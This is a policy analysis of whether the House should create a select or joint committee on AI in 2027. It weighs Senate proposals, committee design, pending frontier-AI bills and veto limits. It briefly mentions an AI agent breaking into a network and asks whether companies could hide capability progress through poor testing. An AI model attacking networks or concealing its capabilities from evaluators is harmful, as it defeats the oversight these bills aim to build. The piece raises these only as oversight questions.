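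Jeffries should win the speakership easily. House Democrats nominated him on 18 November by 251 votes to 11 (Mesa 2026, *Democrats' AI Dilemma*). Delegates from places such as Washington, D.C., who can't vote on final passage in the House, probably cast a few of those 262 votes, but the total suggests a majority well above 218. Johnson could rarely lose more than a handful of Republicans and still win a vote, but Jeffries could probably create a select committee even if a couple of dozen Democrats, some of them chairs, voted against it.

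### What Jeffries has signaled

Mesa writes that Jeffries spent much of the autumn telling Congress to regulate AI. His headline promises for January, however, are "affordability and accountability", which he named in an interview on 25 November (Hakeem Jeffries's office, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries on Meidas Touch*, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had used the same two words in a letter on 19 November, but he added "AI safety" as a third priority. Schroppe (2026) noted in *Jeffries previews Democrats' five opening moves* that Jeffries may have to plan around President Trump.

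A slogan is weak evidence, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the incoming majority thinks the growth of AI demands action. Still, AI will have to compete for time with the cost of living and with investigations of the administration. *Democrats nominate Jeffries for speaker, prep investigations into Trump's orbit* (Sprunt, 2026) reports that Democrats were already preparing those investigations.

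Hakeem Jeffries has already shown how he might organize work on a subject that crosses committees. On 3 December he announced a House Democratic Task Force on Corruption, Accountability and Litigation and asked Joe Neguse of Colorado, the incoming assistant speaker, to chair it. The task force will have its own staff and coordinate regularly with the committee chairs, according to his office's *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Statement Announcing House Democratic Task Force* (2026). Creating it didn't require a House vote, and the committee chairs keep their subpoena power and control over their bills.

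Jeffries could do the same for AI by giving staff and a similar assignment to the existing Democratic commission. But a one-party body suits corruption better than it suits AI. Few Republicans would help investigate their own president, so the corruption task force loses little by leaving them out. By contrast, several House Republicans have sponsored AI bills or asked for votes on AI legislation this year, and any AI law will need Republican votes in the Senate.

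One of Jeffries's aides used Anthropic's Claude to build a tool that analyzed posts by House members and journalists. In September the tool produced a memo advising Jeffries to pursue "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", according to a Washington Sun report that Mesa describes. His office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so the memo isn't evidence of his views. The approach is still tempting, because hearings don't force a divided party to vote. A select committee that only held hearings would also avoid a vote.

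His colleagues have given mixed signals. Ted Lieu, now the caucus chair, argued for a select committee on AI in 2025. Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, doubted in 2018 that the House needed a climate committee, and he has at least as much jurisdiction to protect on AI as he did on climate.

### The proposals

Most of the recent proposals have come from senators, partly because AI has become one of the main subjects of the Senate leadership contest, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer.

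Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called on 29 September for a bipartisan Senate select committee, saying Congress needed a dedicated institution to keep pace with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a 19 November letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, Hickenlooper asked the Senate to consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up. According to Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), the committee would complement the existing ones, keep constant attention on AI, and position Democrats as the party Americans trust on the subject. That last reason may help him persuade his caucus, but it gives Republicans a reason to stay away.

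Van Hollen replied with a plan to pass bipartisan AI bills, create a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers, and have existing committees oversee the industry more closely. He wants a joint committee because AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). The joint committee would hear from a range of experts and develop legislation. Van Hollen would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. Schumer's spokesperson answered that Schumer had been working for months with incoming chairs on an AI agenda for January. Both men would rely on the chairs, but Van Hollen thinks a joint committee is also needed.

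Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, who supports Van Hollen, wants the most powerful version. On 7 December, Slotkin (2026) proposed a joint committee with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry, like the one Congress had for nuclear energy in the 1940s. No committee can pass a law, so she presumably means the authority to report bills, which the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. In an interview the day before, she also called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building data centers and selling powerful chips to China, as Popli (2026) reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Pairing the two proposals could hurt the committee's chances, because opponents of a pause may see the committee as a first step toward one.

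In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, focuses much more narrowly on automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The think tank considers the potential threat serious and urgent enough that Congress should act decisively.

This subject suits an investigation because so much about it is unknown. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation of AI R&D. It is less clear how much full automation would speed up AI progress and how dangerous it would be. The institute still favors some preparation, partly because disruption from AI could provoke a backlash and badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centers.

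### What the House would have to vote for

| Proposal | Subject | What the House would vote on | Needs the Senate? | Needs the president? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee (Luján, Hickenlooper) | AI in general | Nothing | Yes, alone | No |
| Joint committee (Van Hollen) | AI in general | A concurrent resolution or a bill | Yes | Only for a bill |
| Joint committee that can report bills (Slotkin) | AI safety | The same, with new rules on where AI bills go | Yes | Only for a bill |
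| Joint select committee (Center for American Progress) | Automated AI research | A concurrent resolution or a bill | Yes | Only for a bill |
| House select committee (Obernolte and Lieu, 2025) | AI in general | A simple resolution | No | No |

A concurrent resolution must pass both chambers but doesn't go to the president, so it can't be vetoed, though it can be filibustered in the Senate. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would normally need at least four Republicans to end debate on a resolution creating a joint committee. A filibuster could also hold up a Senate select committee.

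The House can create its own select committee on the first day. Pelosi put her second climate committee into the package of House rules in January 2019, so a Democrat who disliked the committee would have had to vote against all the party's new rules to stop it. Jeffries could do the same, or wait a week and hold a separate vote, as McCarthy did with the China committee. Republicans almost never vote for a Democratic rules package, but they could support the AI committee in a separate vote. Since the committee would be most useful with Republican members who want it to succeed, the separate vote looks better.

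### The case for a new committee

The best argument for a select committee is that jurisdiction over AI is divided. The bills on frontier AI, kill switches, testing and research now belong to different committees, and the package that Lieu and Obernolte introduced in April went to seven. A select committee could compare the competing bills and question the same witnesses about all of them. No standing committee can easily do that, because each has jurisdiction over only part of the subject.

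Subpoena power is a relatively weak argument for a select committee. House Democrats couldn't compel AI companies to explain the attacks of summer 2026, but from January the Democratic chairs of standing committees will be able to. Some executives already testify without a new committee, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did days before Slotkin's interview. A select committee would allow one investigation instead of several, with the same staff reading a company's technical records and following up on what they find.

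A committee would also have an obvious source of members in a new caucus. In early December, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran were setting up a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first to focus on the risks of advanced AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The caucus can help members agree, but it can't hold official hearings or demand documents.

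The public seems to want action on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. This support makes it easier to create a committee but doesn't help the committee choose between bills, since supporters of nearly every AI bill can call it a guardrail.

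### The case against

Senators were already arguing about a select committee in November, when Democrats were looking for the quickest way to set guardrails on AI, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Ted Cruz, who will lose the Commerce chair, and Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on Finance, have objected to or questioned moving work away from existing committees, as have some incoming chairs.

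The standing committees have expertise and legislation to defend, as well as their jurisdiction. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to succeed Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework in October, which gives the federal government a role in testing AI, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her committee has staff who know the subject and can start in January. In the House, the Science Committee has already approved bills on testing and research.

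Delay is the more serious objection. A new committee needs members, rooms, staff and a budget before it can hold a useful hearing, and a joint committee needs both chambers to agree on all of these. McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly. A select committee could give leaders a respectable reason to be slower still, since they could answer any request for a vote on a bill by saying that the committee was studying it. Democrats have a motive to delay because AI divides them. In June, Roll Call described one wing as open to compromise and the other as wanting sweeping regulation.

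The House may also end up with too many bodies working on AI. If Democrats renew the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, it could continue its work on the subject, which included a June 2025 hearing titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. Its members would approach AI as a race with China, while a committee on AI safety might conclude that the race is part of the danger. The House could benefit from hearing both views, but the resolution creating an AI committee would have to specify which committee investigates what.

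Concentration could also make lobbying easier, because a company that had to persuade seven chairs would need to persuade only one. Thomas Massie, who leaves the House in January, complained about the industry's influence on Congress as a whole in a post on X quoted by Newsweek, saying that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and set up political committees to fund politicians. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he'll be involved in pushing for strong guardrails over the next few months. The atomic energy committee was very friendly to the industry it oversaw, which shows how concentration can go wrong over decades. A committee that expires after two years has less time to develop such close ties.

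On balance, a House select committee on AI is worth creating if it investigates, works to a short deadline and leaves the standing committees free to move bills in the meantime. A committee that took over every AI bill would start with a fight among Democratic chairs that might take up its first months. A joint committee would have the same problem in both chambers.

### Design choices

**Legislative authority.** The House could give the committee no power over bills, full power to report them, or something in between. The middle option would copy part of the 2002 homeland security model. Standing committees would report their sections by a set date, and the select committee would combine them and recommend how to settle any disagreements. The Speaker could then bring the result to the floor through the Rules Committee. The standing committee chairs would give up less power than if they lost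 the bills, but this only works if Jeffries has decided to hold a vote. If he hasn't, the committee should only investigate and publish draft text.

**Party balance.** An even split would make a bipartisan result more likely but give each party a veto. The 2024 task force on AI was evenly split and took no position on whether to preempt state laws. Congress also evenly split a 2011 joint select committee on the deficit. Its plan was guaranteed a quick vote in both chambers, but the 12 members never agreed on a plan. A committee dominated by Democrats could finish a bill that no Republican senator would support. A majority of one, like the 7–6 panel that investigated the shooting in Butler, lets the committee finish its work while keeping the minority close enough to influence it. Who the members are may matter more than the ratio. Democrats who want to keep state laws and Democrats who would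 trade them away both need seats, or they will just have the same argument on the House floor.

The chair should be able to issue subpoenas after consulting the senior Republican. If both had to agree, either one could protect a company by blocking a demand for its records. Enforcing subpoenas is harder. The House can hold a witness in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and Trump's department may not want to pursue companies that signed his September commitment. The House could sue instead, though a case might outlast the committee. Most large AI companies probably wouldn't risk openly refusing while they are asking Congress for a national law, but they could delay.

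The committee would have to keep some evidence secret, because an account of how an AI agent broke into a network could help other attackers and companies will want to protect their trade secrets. Hickok and Rotenberg warn against letting secrecy become a habit. They supported Schumer's effort to write bipartisan AI legislation in 2023 but objected to his off-the-record meetings, which they now call a consequential mistake. The committee could take technical evidence in private and publish a summary, but hear all testimony on policy in public.

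The 2024 task force had no staff of its own. A select committee would need engineers and security specialists as well as lawyers, and AI companies pay them far more than Congress does. The committee could borrow some from the federal testing center and the Government Accountability Office. Its staff would disperse when it closed, taking what they had learned with them, so Van Hollen's idea of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would complement a temporary committee. The committee could use the office's expertise, and the office could retain that expertise after the committee closed.

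The resolution creating the committee should set a 2027 deadline for its main recommendations and let it follow up until the Congress ends. The Armed Services committees write the NDAA for fiscal 2028 in the spring, and a select committee created in January could probably send them a few narrow proposals by the end of April, such as rules on reporting serious incidents. The harder questions would take until summer at least, and leaving them until 2028 would put them in the middle of a presidential campaign.

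### What would happen to the waiting bills

Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and the Speaker will have to refer them again. A select committee would probably focus mainly on two texts.

The first is Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The July version, H.R. 9925, set uniform national standards partly to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance. It also required model cards, public descriptions of what a model can do and how its makers tested it. Trahan's November revisions would keep stronger state laws in force and expand federal power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, the revised bill would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, although it would set no binding federal safety standards.

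The second is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would also create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block models, and it would leave stronger state laws in place. Beyond that, Transformer reports, it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. No committee can vote on the draft until a member introduces it.

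The two texts overlap enough for one committee to combine them, and hearings could help answer the questions their differences raise. If the FRONTIER Act sets no standards, how would the regulator decide that a model was dangerous enough to block? If the SAFE AI Act limits the growth of capabilities, what would the government measure, and could a company hide progress by testing its models badly? On liability, the committee could use the attack on Hugging Face as a test case and ask what the company lost, who caused the loss and whether existing law already lets it sue.

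Without a select committee, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would probably both go first to Energy and Commerce, though the SAFE AI Act's liability section would also bring in Judiciary. Pallone could handle both bills, since he will control the markup schedule and already helps lead the Democratic commission. He could start from the commission's framework if Jeffries has it by then. A select committee would help him most with the parts he doesn't control, such as the liability section.

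Preemption would remain the hardest part. Jay Obernolte sponsored the July bill, and the revised bill drops much of the uniformity he wanted. A select committee that included both him and Trahan could look for a compromise, perhaps preempting state laws for a limited time on a few subjects where the federal rule was at least as strict. The effort might fail, but the two have already written two texts together, more than any pair of chairs has.

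Less controversial bills shouldn't wait for a select committee. The Science Committee unanimously approved the bills for the testing center and the shared research resource. Lofgren could hold those votes again in February, and the House could pass both bills under suspension of the rules before a select committee had finished hiring staff.

### What a Republican president can stop

Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators even if Democrats hold 56 seats, and probably a few dozen House Republicans. Trump called the September alarm a hoax and wants a national framework that displaces state laws, while the two Democratic-led texts preserve stronger state laws. Unless another crisis changes his mind, he will probably ask for preemption in return for his signature, and Democrats will have to decide how much to give up for enforceable federal rules. They could attach some provisions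 to the NDAA, as the Solarium commission did, but a new regulator with the power to block models would be much harder to pass that way.

Trump's signature wouldn't guarantee results either. His appointees would run the new regulator, and he has already declined to enforce the TikTok law. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to start, so if he signed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

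These limits should affect how a committee writes its bill. Injured people and companies could bring liability claims in court no matter who ran the Commerce Department, and whistleblowers could enforce their protections the same way if the bill let them sue. But a power to block dangerous models depends almost entirely on the official who holds it. A committee drafting for 2027 would do well to put more weight on duties that private parties can enforce, and to write the regulator's powers without assuming who will be in office.
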